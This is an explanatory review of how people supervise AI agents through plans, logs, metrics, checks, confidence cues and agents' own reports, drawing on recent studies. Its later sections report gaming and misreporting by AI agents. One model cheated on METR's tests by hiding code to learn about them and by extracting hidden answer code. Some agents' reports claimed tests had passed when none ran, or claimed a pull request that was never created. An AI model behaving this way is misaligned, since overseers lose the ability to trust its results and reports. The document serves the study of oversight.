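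Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a fault in a live website, and the agent reads the settings for the test version by mistake. She could spot the error if she saw the file name "test-settings", but not if she saw only "Read 3 files", which, like the valve light at Three Mile Island, would look the same in either case. Even the file name would help much less if she didn't know that the site had two sets of settings.

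The evidence that seeing file names helps comes from developers' accounts of errors they used to catch. Neither side offered a count of errors caught before and after the change. But the developers' accounts fit the case of the user who stopped an agent in the wrong folder. They also suggest that making the names available on request may not be enough, because a developer will expand the line if she already suspects that the agent has read the wrong file, and seeing the name was often what made her suspect it.

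## Do plans and summaries of next steps help people steer?

When an agent says what it will do next, its supervisor can object before it spends time and money or does something nobody can undo. A log or an on-screen file name shows only what the agent has already done. If an agent texted the wrong appointment time to 5,000 patients, even an accurate log would show the error only after the texts were sent. But if the agent had first said it would take the times from last month's timetable, a receptionist could have told it that the timetable had changed.

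A plan also gives the supervisor something to compare later actions with. A log entry showing that an agent opened a payroll file is hard to judge by itself, but it's a good reason to interrupt if the agreed plan involved only appointment records. This works only if the plan rules some actions out, and a plan to "clean the data" rules out almost nothing an agent might do to a dataset.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) follows Sheridan in dividing a supervisor's work into planning the task, teaching it to the machine, monitoring, intervening, and learning from the result. It argues that with agents, the important work moves to before and after the run. Someone delegating to an agent has to state in advance many of the reasons behind a task that a human colleague would pick up from conversation. Software developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026)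 described doing some of this early work, revising plans with their agents and suggesting solutions before the agents started.

### An experiment with editable plans

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether people are better at judging an agent, and get better results from it, when they take part in its work. The 248 people in the analysis, all recruited online, each did six everyday jobs with an agent: exchanging currency, paying off a credit card, booking a television repair, changing an alarm, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan. The agent wrote a numbered plan for each job, then turned each main step into a single action in a simulated environment, so no real money moved.

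Some participants could edit the plan by adding, deleting, rewriting or splitting steps, and the rest had to accept it. Similarly, some could approve or correct each action, and the rest accepted whatever the agent did. The agent's plans were flawed for the first three jobs and correct for the other three.

Participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. The researchers counted their trust as calibrated when they trusted a plan with full marks for quality or distrusted one with a lower mark.

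| What people could change | Nothing | Actions only | Plan only | Plan and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 63 | 64 | 61 | 60 |
| Average plan quality, from 1 to 5 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| Calibrated trust in the plan | 51% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Correct results | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

Editing the plan made people less confident in it and made the job more mentally demanding, but it didn't improve their calibration. The differences in correct results were not significant across the six jobs as a whole.

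These averages combine jobs where editing the plan helped with jobs where it hurt. The plan for the currency job put two exchanges into one step. The software performed only one action per step, so it missed one of the exchanges, and the job failed for everyone who couldn't edit the plan. Among those who could, 10% to 13% got it right. The plan for the alarm job was correct from the start, and editing made the results worse. About 92% of people who had to accept that plan got the right result, compared with 79% of those who could change it.

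Editing lowered the average quality of all three correct plans. People deleted steps 394 times and split them 126 times, so they may have removed details that the agent needed.

Correcting the agent's actions helped most with the trip to Japan. The plan was correct, but the agent usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Only 3% to 6% of people who left the actions to the agent got the right result, compared with 22% to 23% of those who could correct them.

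### Why the flawed plans looked sound

The figures for each job imply that people who couldn't edit the plans distrusted 13% of the flawed plans and 13% of the correct ones, so their discrimination, measured by d', was zero. They scored 50% for calibrated trust because they trusted nearly all the plans and half the plans were correct.

Some of this trust was reasonable, because the flawed credit card plan still led to the right result in 78% of the runs where people couldn't change anything. The currency plan is better evidence of misplaced trust. It never worked unless someone edited it, yet about 84% of the people who couldn't edit it trusted it.

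He and colleagues think the plans misled people because they seemed plausible. The plans all had a clear, logical structure and covered most of what the task required. One participant wrote, "The plans look nice, I do not find any space for improvement." But a language model can write a flawed plan as neatly as a correct one, so readers can learn very little from a plan's neatness about whether it is correct.

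The flaw in the currency plan was also hard to see from the plan itself. A bank clerk could easily follow a step that contained two exchanges. The step failed only because of how the software turned steps into actions, which a tutorial had explained beforehand. He et al. suggest showing the predicted action beside each step. Someone who saw two exchanges in the step but only one in the action might notice the problem.

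Even when a plan received full marks, the result was wrong about a third of the time, usually because the agent filled in a detail of an action incorrectly or failed to produce a valid action.

The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model several generations older than those of 2026. Newer agents should produce far fewer invalid actions, so the success rates are out of date. The finding about people's judgment may hold for longer, because better models also write more convincing plans.

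The experiment had other limits. Participants handled imaginary money for a bonus of five pence per good plan or correct result, and they might read a plan for their own savings more carefully. People in a pilot study had also considered all three jobs with flawed plans riskier, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of a flawed plan from that of a risky job.

### Preventing errors and catching them

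Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, had 48 people supervise agents on live websites. They compared four oversight strategies, which differed in how the person and the agent divided the work and how closely the person was involved. Agents took problematic actions less often under the plan-based strategies. But once a problematic action was visible, those strategies did not improve people's success at intervening as much.

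Some invented numbers show why both results matter. If agents take $r$ problematic actions per 100 jobs, and supervisors correct a share $q$ of them, the number left uncorrected is

$$U = r(1-q)$$

Suppose that without a plan an AI takes 20 problematic actions and supervisors correct 40% of them, which leaves 12. If approving a plan first halves the number of problematic actions to 10 and supervisors still correct 40%, only 6 remain. The plan has then halved the number of uncorrected actions, even though supervisors are no better at catching errors. But if supervisors watch less carefully because they have approved a plan, and correct only 10%, then 9 remain and half the benefit is lost.

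There is some reason to expect supervisors to relax. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic-UI*, list less close monitoring as one of the likely benefits of planning with an agent. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. (A later section looks at how often agents abandon their plans.)

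The problems that remain after someone approves a plan may also be harder to recognise, because the obvious ones have already gone. Suppose a plan includes the step "complete the booking form", and the agent ticks a box that lets the hotel share the customer's details with advertisers. The supervisor could easily untick the box, but ticking it looks like any other part of filling in a form. This fits what Chen and colleagues heard from participants. Whether people intervened depended partly on whether they could recognise a risky moment as one that needed their judgment.

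Magentic-UI's requests for approval before irreversible actions can help at such moments, because they appear even when the action belongs to a plan that the user has accepted. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) likewise treats previewing a plan and confirming a step as separate safeguards, since a preview shows the intended workflow and a confirmation concerns the next action. (How people respond to approval prompts is a matter for a later section.)

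### Writing the plan together

In Magentic-UI, the agent first asks a question if the request is unclear. It then shows a plan in ordinary sentences. The user can edit the plan directly or change it by sending a message. The agent starts only after the user accepts the plan, and if it needs a new plan later, it asks for approval again.

Users can edit a plan to add knowledge the agent lacks, even when their request is clear. Mozannar and colleagues give the example of someone who wants a charger for a Microsoft laptop. The agent might reasonably plan to look on Amazon, but a user who knows that only Microsoft's site sells the official charger can change that step.

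Mozannar and colleagues present the benefits of joint planning as hypotheses. They evaluated the agent through standard benchmarks, tests with simulated users, qualitative studies with real users, and safety tests. The benchmark runs had no user to approve or edit the plan, so those scores measure how well the agent works alone.

*Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that puts the plan inside a researcher's project document. The researcher can give each step to the agent or keep it, run the steps one at a time, correct the output of any step, and rewrite the steps that follow. Sixteen researchers used it on unfinished questions from their own projects and also used an ordinary chat with the same underlying agent.

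Participants gave Cocoa a median rating of 4 out of 5 for how easily they could steer it towards doing something helpful, and gave the chat a 3. Their ratings of ease of use and usefulness did not differ significantly between the two. Participants also edited 28 of the 86 steps in the plans and added 12 new ones.

Participants spent 34% of the session inspecting output when they used Cocoa and 54% when they used the chat. Feng and colleagues see this as a move from passive reading to active steering, but people may also have checked less. The study didn't count the errors that they caught or missed.

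Seven of the participants then used Cocoa for a week. One said that its steps for writing search queries and finding papers gave them "more faith" that they were covering the field well, but the trial didn't test how well they covered it. In the earlier comparison, the chat had no editable plan, so we can't tell from the ratings how much of the better steering came from the plan and how much from Cocoa's other features.

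### A plan that hides the decisive choice

Suppose a software company raised its subscription price at the start of April, and a manager asks an agent whether the increase made more customers leave. The agent proposes this plan:

1. Load the customer and billing records for January to June.
2. Clean the data by removing test accounts, duplicates and inactive customers.
3. Compare the share of customers who cancelled before and after the increase.
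4. Write a one-page summary with a chart.

It looks like a competent piece of work, and most managers would probably approve it. The decisive choice is in the last two words of step 2. The agent intends to count customers as inactive if they haven't logged in for 60 days, but these customers are still paying, and people who hardly use a product are especially likely to leave when it costs more. The (invented) results depend on whether the agent includes them:

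| Customers who cancelled | January to March | April to June |
|---|---|---|
| All customers | 400 of 10,000 (4%) | 700 of 10,000 (7%) |
| Active customers only | 240 of 8,000 (3%) | 260 of 8,000 (3.25%) |

The share of customers leaving rose by three percentage points after the price increase, and nearly all of the extra cancellations came from the customers the agent removed. If the agent follows its plan, it will report that the increase made almost no difference, and the chart won't show the rise or where it came from.

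A better version of step 2 would make the choice visible:

- **Choice:** Remove test accounts and duplicates, and leave out customers who have not logged in for 60 days, because they may have abandoned their accounts.
- **Alternative:** Keep those customers, because they still pay and can still cancel.
- **When to stop:** Calculate the change in cancellations both ways. If the two answers differ by more than one percentage point, stop and ask before writing the summary.

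The manager doesn't need to know any statistics to see that paying customers should count. Even if she reads the plan carelessly and approves it, the agent will find increases of 0.25 and 3 points, and will have to stop. The new wording also makes it easier to notice when the agent departs from the plan. If it delivers a summary without calculating both figures, she can tell that it didn't do what it agreed to.

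Spelling out every step this way would make the plan too long to read. One participant in He and colleagues' study found the plans "far, far too detailed", though those were for jobs like setting an alarm. It makes more sense to expand only the steps that could change the answer. An agent may fail to identify those steps, so a supervisor could require every plan to state who or what the analysis will leave out, even if the agent rates the exclusion as unimportant.

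### When a plan goes out of date

The agent wrote its plan before opening the company's records, so it didn't have information on how many customers were inactive, or whether some had annual contracts they couldn't cancel until December. The manager didn't have this information either, so her approval meant only that the method seemed reasonable given what they both expected to find.

Longer plans are more likely to need changing. If each step has a 5% chance of revealing something that should alter the rest, a 14-step plan has about an even chance of reaching its last step unchanged ($0.95^{13} \approx 0.51$). In *Plan-Then-Execute*, people couldn't revise the plan once the agent had started, so someone who noticed only then that a currency exchange was missing couldn't add it.

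The supervisor's goal can change too. Researchers using Cocoa often worked out what they wanted to explore only after seeing the results of the first few steps, and then rewrote the later ones. For open-ended work such as brainstorming, some preferred to plan one step at a time. A short summary of next steps, updated during the run, suits this kind of work better than a full plan because it can reflect what the agent has just found. But it can't show the supervisor the plan for the whole job, and it only helps if she is there to read it.

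Facts can also change after an agent has read them. *EnvOS* (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on ten tasks in which a fact changed without notice during the run. The agent failed all ten when nothing showed it the current information, and succeeded in all ten when a review step did. A supervisor comparing the failed runs with an approved plan might have found nothing wrong, since an agent can follow every step correctly using an outdated fact.

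Reusing an old plan carries a similar risk. Magentic-UI lets people save the plan from a successful job and attach it to a new one, which saves effort on routine work. If the software company reused its plan after its next price increase, it would also reuse the rule about 60 days without a login, even if it had since added an app that customers could use for months without logging in again.

He and colleagues suggest letting the agent do a trial run first, so people can see both the plan and a simulated outcome before deciding whether to get involved. For the subscription analysis, the agent could try its method on 200 accounts and list the customers it removed. The manager would then see the names of people who paid their bill last week, which would be much harder to overlook than the word "inactive".

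## What do metrics and passed checks show about progress?

Once an agent starts carrying out its plan, its supervisor often follows the work through numbers. Suppose a gym owner asks an agent to write a program that works out what each member owes. It has to add up approved charges, subtract refunds and ignore cancelled charges. The owner might see four kinds of measure:

- **Activity:** how much the agent has done, such as writing 140 lines of code in three minutes.
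- **Passed checks:** how many tests the work has met, such as five out of five.
- **Stated confidence:** an estimate of how likely the work is to be right, such as 95%.
- **Outcome:** what happens when people use the work, such as whether members get correct bills.

If the program ignores refunds, the first three measures could all look good. The agent writes about as many lines with or without the mistake. The checks will catch it only if one of them includes a refund, and the confidence estimate will drop only if whatever produces it responds to the mistake. A member's bill would be wrong, but the owner would still have to notice the error, and by then the gym would have overcharged someone.

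Outcome measures come closest to showing whether work is heading in the right direction, but only if people choose the right outcome to measure. In the hospital's reminder study, missed appointments fell from 11% to 7%, but the share of empty slots stayed at 16%.

### Much more code, a few more releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how much extra activity turns into finished software. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

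| What developers produced | Increase after adopting the tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (published versions) | 1.3 times |

A manager who counted lines of code would think that output had risen seventeenfold, but the number of published versions rose by only 30%.

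Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to human bottlenecks. Someone still has to review the code, combine it with other people's and decide when to publish. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI output and human effort is 0.25, which means that more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. A simple version of their model shows how strong this effect is. Let $X$ be the code arriving at a stage, $H$ the human effort available there, and $Y$ what comes out. If both inputs start at 1 and matter equally (an assumption made here for simplicity), then

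$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}X^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

Doubling the code raises $Y$ by 21%. Even unlimited code would raise it by only 26% unless people also reviewed more.

Releases aren't the final outcome either, since software can be released and never used. Demirer and colleagues also found that the number of new apps has grown since mid-2025 in four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, but total use of new apps in the first three months after release hasn't increased in any of them. The new apps may be worse, or people may not have found them yet, and we can't tell which from the data. The study also leaves out software that companies build for themselves, where the pattern could differ.

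### What a rising count can leave out

A company can reach a target for finished work while checking that work less carefully. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A merged pull request is a change that has been added to the product's code.

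The company reached the goal in ten months. The average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests in April 2026, compared with 21.2 a month in early 2025. But the total number of pull requests had more than tripled, while the number of people reviewing them had grown by only half. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many to deal with, and the reviews changed:

| Share of pull requests that received | Before | By April 2026 |
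|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

None of this affected the company's target, the number of pull requests, because a pull request counts the same whether a colleague reads every line or approves it without comment.

He and colleagues looked for signs that quality had suffered. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features. The researchers take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But developers reverse a faulty change only after someone notices the fault, so the reversal rate can miss unnoticed defects, especially when fewer people are reading the code.

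Public projects show a weaker version of the same pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI-related projects from 224 organisations. Pull requests with signs of AI use were less likely to get a human review, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when results were weighted by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for much of it.

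### Passed checks and silent defects

A passed check is better evidence of progress than a line count because the work could have failed it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied how people respond to passed checks when the checks miss something. They first interviewed 12 regular users of AI, who often judged an agent's work by whether the result appeared to function. One said they rarely looked at what a coding agent was doing "unless it is not working".

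The main experiment had 36 participants, all with at least basic knowledge of Python. Each used a coding agent on six short tasks, one of which was much like the gym owner's. The agent's first attempt was correct on two tasks. On two others it had an obvious defect that made the checks fail, and on the remaining two it had a silent defect that the checks did not catch. Participants could read and edit the code, try their own examples, and question the agent. They had to pass the checks before handing in their work, but were told in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

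Before the checks ran, there was a one in three chance that the agent's code was correct. A pass ruled out the obvious defects, which raised the chance to one in two. The checks were therefore useful, but half of the code that passed at the first attempt was still wrong. (A real agent would probably make fewer mistakes, so a pass would usually leave less doubt.)

Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of the 71 tasks with a usable result. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed to fix it, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence also varied little from one task to another, although some defects were much harder to find:

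| Task | Silent defect | Fixed | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping classes | Merged classes that were back to back | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |
| List who attended each class | Left out people's second classes | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Report each machine's status | Used the first reading listed, not the latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
| Order a waiting list | Used the first request listed, not the earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
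| Merge duplicate tags | Treated "HIIT" and "hiit" as different | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
| Total each member's charges | Ignored refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |

In 65 of the 71 tasks, people did more than run the required checks, but in only 40 did they examine a risk connected with the task's requirements. In 35 of those 40, they produced evidence that could expose the defect, in 30 they recognised it, and in 26 they fixed it. They fixed two more defects without a targeted test. In 29 of the 43 failures, the person never examined a relevant risk.

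The billing task shows why an extra test may not help. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily expose the error, because the program handled both correctly. Testing a member with a £40 charge and a £40 refund would expose it, because the total should be zero and the faulty program gives £40. A test is useful when correct and faulty programs would give different results, and someone has to think of refunds before they can write this one.

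Programming experience seemed to help. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who used AI agents more often were no better at fixing the defects.

Time spent and self-rated thoroughness distinguished successes from failures better than confidence did. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, although some of the extra time probably went on fixing the code. They rated the thoroughness of their checking at 4.14 out of 5 when they succeeded and 3.49 when they failed. A supervisor could rate her own checking in the same way, since knowing that she checked less thoroughly than usual is a better reason to look again than a general feeling of doubt.

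### The effect of seeing a failure

A failed check may make people more careful for a while. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects in tasks that came right after one with an obvious failure, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between.

These groups contained only 12 and 6 people, so a few different outcomes could change the results considerably. Two more successes among the 11 attempts would have raised the rate from 9% to 27%. The difference was only just significant (p = 0.046), and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. People also fixed about as many silent defects before encountering an obvious failure as they did afterwards.

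Feedback on results may have had a larger effect. After three tasks, participants found out which of their solutions were correct. They fixed 10 of 36 silent defects before this feedback and 18 of 35 in the second half. They checked as often as before but were better at recognising defects. Some of the improvement may have come from practice. Their average confidence on these tasks hardly changed, from 4.17 to 4.09.

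The experiment used short, low-stakes tasks with defects that the researchers had planted. It measured how often participants fixed faulty code but not how often they wrongly changed correct code, so those who fixed more defects may have been more suspicious of all the code rather than better at spotting faults.

### Stated accuracy and the errors people never see

Developers often publish an AI system's accuracy on a set of test cases. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, tested whether such figures affect how much people trust a model. In large randomised experiments, they measured trust by asking people about it and by counting how often people changed their predictions to match the model's. Trust depended on both the stated accuracy and the accuracy people observed for themselves, and the observed accuracy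 could change how much the stated figure mattered.

A supervisor who judges an agent by her experience with it is likely to overestimate its accuracy, because she can count only the errors she notices. Suppose an agent is wrong 20% of the time and she catches 39% of its errors, the overall rate in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment. She will see errors in about 8% of its work, so it will appear to be 92% accurate instead of 80%. If she then checks less because the agent seems reliable, she will catch fewer errors and it will appear even more accurate.

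### Confidence scores

A confidence score applies to one result at a time, so a supervisor can use it to decide which results to check. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 people to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, using details from the 1994 US census such as age, education and occupation. After making a prediction, participants could keep it or use the AI's. Half of them saw a confidence score, worded as how many times out of 10 the AI was right about similar people.

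When people saw the AI's confidence score, they chose its answer more often if its confidence was above 80%. Without the score, they chose it about equally often whether or not it was likely to be right. Showing the score also worked when people had to decide whether to use the AI's prediction before seeing it, which is closer to delegating a task.

But the score didn't make people's final answers more accurate. On average, the people were right 65% of the time and the AI 75%. The cases that were hard for the AI were hard for people too, and the AI was more accurate than people at every confidence level. If the AI has a 55% chance of being right about someone and a person has a 52% chance, replacing the AI's answer with the person's makes the final answer slightly less likely to be right, even though the person is right to doubt the AI. When the AI was very confident, people usually agreed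 with it already, so the score changed few answers.

A low confidence score is more useful to someone who can do more than guess. The pilots who saw a decision aid's confidence change could try a different response to the ice, and they had fewer stalls. A hospital analyst whose agent is only 55% sure of a patient match can look up the patient's address if she sees that score.

The score also has to be accurate. Zhang and colleagues confirmed that their model's confidence matched how often it was right, and warned that this isn't true of every model. An agent that confidently misreads a code will give a high score to every result that depends on the misreading.

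In a second, much smaller experiment, nine people saw which details had pushed each prediction up or down. This explanation didn't detectably change when they relied on the AI, but nine people are too few to rule out an effect.

### Telling people the agent is unsure

An AI system can also express doubt in words, such as "I'm not sure…". Asisof, Sou and Nißen (2026), in *Keeping Agents Honest*, studied these cues in an online experiment with 196 people and a field study with 145. They argue that the cues encourage people to verify answers, and report that the cues improved people's experience of using the system.

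People who verified answers using the agent's explanation reported less trust and reliance than those who checked the sources of information, but they found the process more seamless. Asisof and colleagues see this as a trade-off between trust and convenience, and they conclude that users need some basic expertise to verify answers efficiently. The findings don't show whether the answers people trusted less were wrong.

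Like any other display, these cues can help people find errors only if they appear more often beside wrong answers than right ones.

### When a measure becomes a target

The software company measured merged pull requests and also asked its engineers to produce twice as many. Goodhart's law is the observation that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. A measure is useful because it usually rises along with something people want. Once people try to raise the number itself, they may find a way to do so without producing what it was supposed to represent.

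He and colleagues checked whether developers at the company had gamed the target. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, whereas it would have shrunk if developers had split their work into smaller pieces to raise the count. The count did not jump when the chief technology officer announced the goal. It rose as each developer started using AI and kept rising with further use. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the increase. The researchers concluded that developers had not simply gamed the target, but they note that none of these tests measures how valuable the extra code was.

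A June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gives a clearer example of Goodhart's law. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, tried to measure how long a task the model could handle. It used the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this length is how long the task would take a person, not how long the AI runs.

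The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the tests it would face. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard set-up. The result depended heavily on how METR scored those attempts:

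| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range where the tests are reliable |

Someone who saw only how many tests the model passed couldn't tell which tasks it solved and which it cheated on. Counting every cheating attempt as a failure may underestimate the model, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Leaving those attempts out removes much of the evidence on long tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. Its view that the model was not far ahead of its rivals is based partly on other test scores, which OpenAI supplied. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication, although METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

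The same thing can happen with the checks on an ordinary task. Suppose the hospital analyst tells her agent to keep working until every check passes, and one check requires that nobody waited more than 200 days for a routine appointment. The swapped dates make one patient appear to have waited eleven months. The agent could investigate the dates, or it could delete the patient's record as an error. Either would satisfy the check, but deleting the record would also remove the best sign that the dates were wrong. The analyst could make this harder by counting the records before and after the run with software that the agent can't change. (An agent may also claim that tests passed when none ran, which the next section covers.)

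### Research that ran smoothly in the wrong direction

An agent can go in the wrong direction without cheating. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two research papers that were not yet public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a model's input data no longer matches what the model was designed for. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use, and access to powerful computers. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the results as if reviewing them for a major AI conference.

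The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, fixed technical faults, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People stepped in only to fix a software bug, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. Before the experiment, 9 of 11 collaborators predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. A panel showing completed experiments would have made the agents' progress look excellent.

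The original authors rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6. They found the experiments poorly justified and the conclusions unsupported. One agent had tested a few possible signals inside a model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal could work. The reviewer called this "a huge leap".

Both agents started with reasonable ideas, similar to the original authors' own. But they gave up their most ambitious ones within ten hours, often after a test too small to be conclusive. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but chose its approach after 5. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating, and the agents readily dropped attractive claims that their experiments didn't support.

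Some of the available information did point to the problem. The agents had to have their drafts reviewed by another AI agent, which saw only the finished paper and didn't recommend acceptance in any of the fifteen rounds. Its comments included many of the original authors' main criticisms, mixed in with many minor ones. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims, but they needed to reconsider the whole approach. Both also gave too much weight to a more lenient AI reviewer that had recommended accepting early drafts.

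If a person had been supervising the research, a count of completed experiments would have given her little reason to intervene. She would have learned more by comparing the planned 42 hours of exploration with the actual 5, or by asking what each discarded idea had failed to do. A small test on hand-picked examples is a weak reason to abandon an idea, and after five hours there was still plenty of time to run a better test.

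The study covered only two papers. The reviewers knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own ways of answering the questions. Another run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, had nearly all the same problems. Newer models may do better, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some of them.

It is also unclear how far a supervisor could rely on the AI reviewer's verdicts. The reviewer rejected two bad papers but had no good paper to judge, so one that rejected everything would have produced the same record.

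## How far can the agent's own report be trusted?

When a run ends, the supervisor often reads only the agent's self-report, its message about what it did and what resulted. Unlike the designed displays of earlier automation, this report comes from the agent whose work the supervisor has to judge. Researchers can compare it with the action log, a record of the agent's actions written by the surrounding software, not the agent.

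### How much of the work a report mentions

In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) compared coding agents' plans, logs and reports. They used SWE-chat, a public collection of 5,851 sessions that developers recorded while working on their own projects. The logs contain 355,942 actions. They sorted the contents of the plans, logs and reports into the same six types, such as reading a file, editing one or running a command.

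Their measure of omission is the share of logged actions that no claim in the report refers to:

$$\text{Omission} = 1 - \frac{\text{logged actions that a claim refers to}}{\text{all logged actions}}$$

Divergence measures how far the agent departed from its plan:

$$\text{Divergence} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{LCS}(P,L)}{|P|}$$

Here $P$ is the list of planned steps, $|P|$ is the number of steps in it and $L$ is the log. $\mathrm{LCS}$ is the length of the longest series of steps that appears in the same order in both $P$ and $L$, even if other steps come between them.

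Suppose the gym owner's agent plans to read the billing program, edit it and run the tests. It reads files seven times and edits the program three times, but never runs a test. It then reports, "I changed the program to subtract refunds. All tests pass." The first claim refers to one of the ten actions and the second to none, so omission is 0.9. Two of the three planned steps appear in the log in the right order, so divergence is 1 − 2/3, or about 0.33.

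Omission differs from falsehood. Most of the nine actions missing from this report are file reads that the owner doesn't need to know about. The false claim about the tests doesn't add to the number of omissions, because the log contains no test run to leave out.

Average omission was 0.906, so the reports referred to about 9% of the agents' actions. This figure mainly shows how brief the reports were, and a summary has to be shorter than a log. The median session had 59 actions, while the median report made four claims. Because the researchers matched each claim to at most one action, four claims could cover at most 7% of 59 actions, even if one of them was "I updated all twelve payment pages". Sessions with short logs raised the average above that.

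The researchers also tested how much of the log a reader could rebuild from the report. A language model read each report and listed the types of action it implied. Its average F1 score was 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. F1 penalises both wrong entries and missing ones, so short reports also limit the score. A reader who correctly listed five of 59 actions, and nothing else, would score only 0.16.

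A supervisor who has only the report therefore knows little about how the agent reached its result. How much the report leaves out is also a poor indicator of bad work, since omission was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where developers later changed or removed the agent's code.

### When the agent departs from its plan

In the 2,646 sessions where Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich could measure how far agents diverged from their plans, agents abandoned an average of 28% of their planned steps. Developers were no more likely to change the code afterwards when an agent had departed from its plan, so the departures weren't a sign of poor work. But a supervisor who has approved a plan can't assume that the agent carried it out.

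The researchers also asked whether reports resemble the plan more than the work. They calculated the share of the report's steps that appear in the same order in the plan, and subtracted the corresponding share for the log:

$$\text{Repair} = \frac{\mathrm{LCS}(R,P)}{|R|} - \frac{\mathrm{LCS}(R,L)}{|R|}$$

$R$ is the series of steps that the report implies. The gym report implies an edit followed by a test run. Both are in the plan but only the edit is in the log, so the score is 1 − 0.5, or +0.5. A positive score means the report is closer to the plan than to the log.

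The median score was zero, so reports did not generally lean towards the plan. But they leaned towards it more as divergence increased (correlation 0.55).

Part of this correlation follows from the formulas. The score can be positive only when the agent departs from the plan, because if it carries out every planned step in order, anything in its report that matches the plan must also match the log. The researchers adjusted for the lengths of the plan, log and report, but that doesn't remove this effect. They caution that their finding concerns the order of steps and doesn't show that the agents meant to mislead or got the outcome wrong.

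### How often reports make unsupported claims

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tried to measure false claims as well. A language model judged whether the log supported each claim that simple matching rules couldn't settle, and a person then judged 99 of the same claims without seeing the model's verdicts. The model and the person agreed on only 55. The model judged 66 of the claims to be supported, while the person judged 36 to be. Cohen's kappa was 0.185, on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Because the check was so unreliable, the researchers drew no conclusion about how often reports are false.

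The cases checked by hand include unsupported claims. One agent reported that all tests had passed, but its log contained only searches through the test files. Another reported creating a pull request, but its log contained no command to create one.

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) used human judgment to check 435 reports from the same collection and found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of them (37%). They counted a claim as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or were not enough to establish it, so some of these claims may have been true. One researcher made the judgments and another verified them, which is weaker evidence than two independent judgments.

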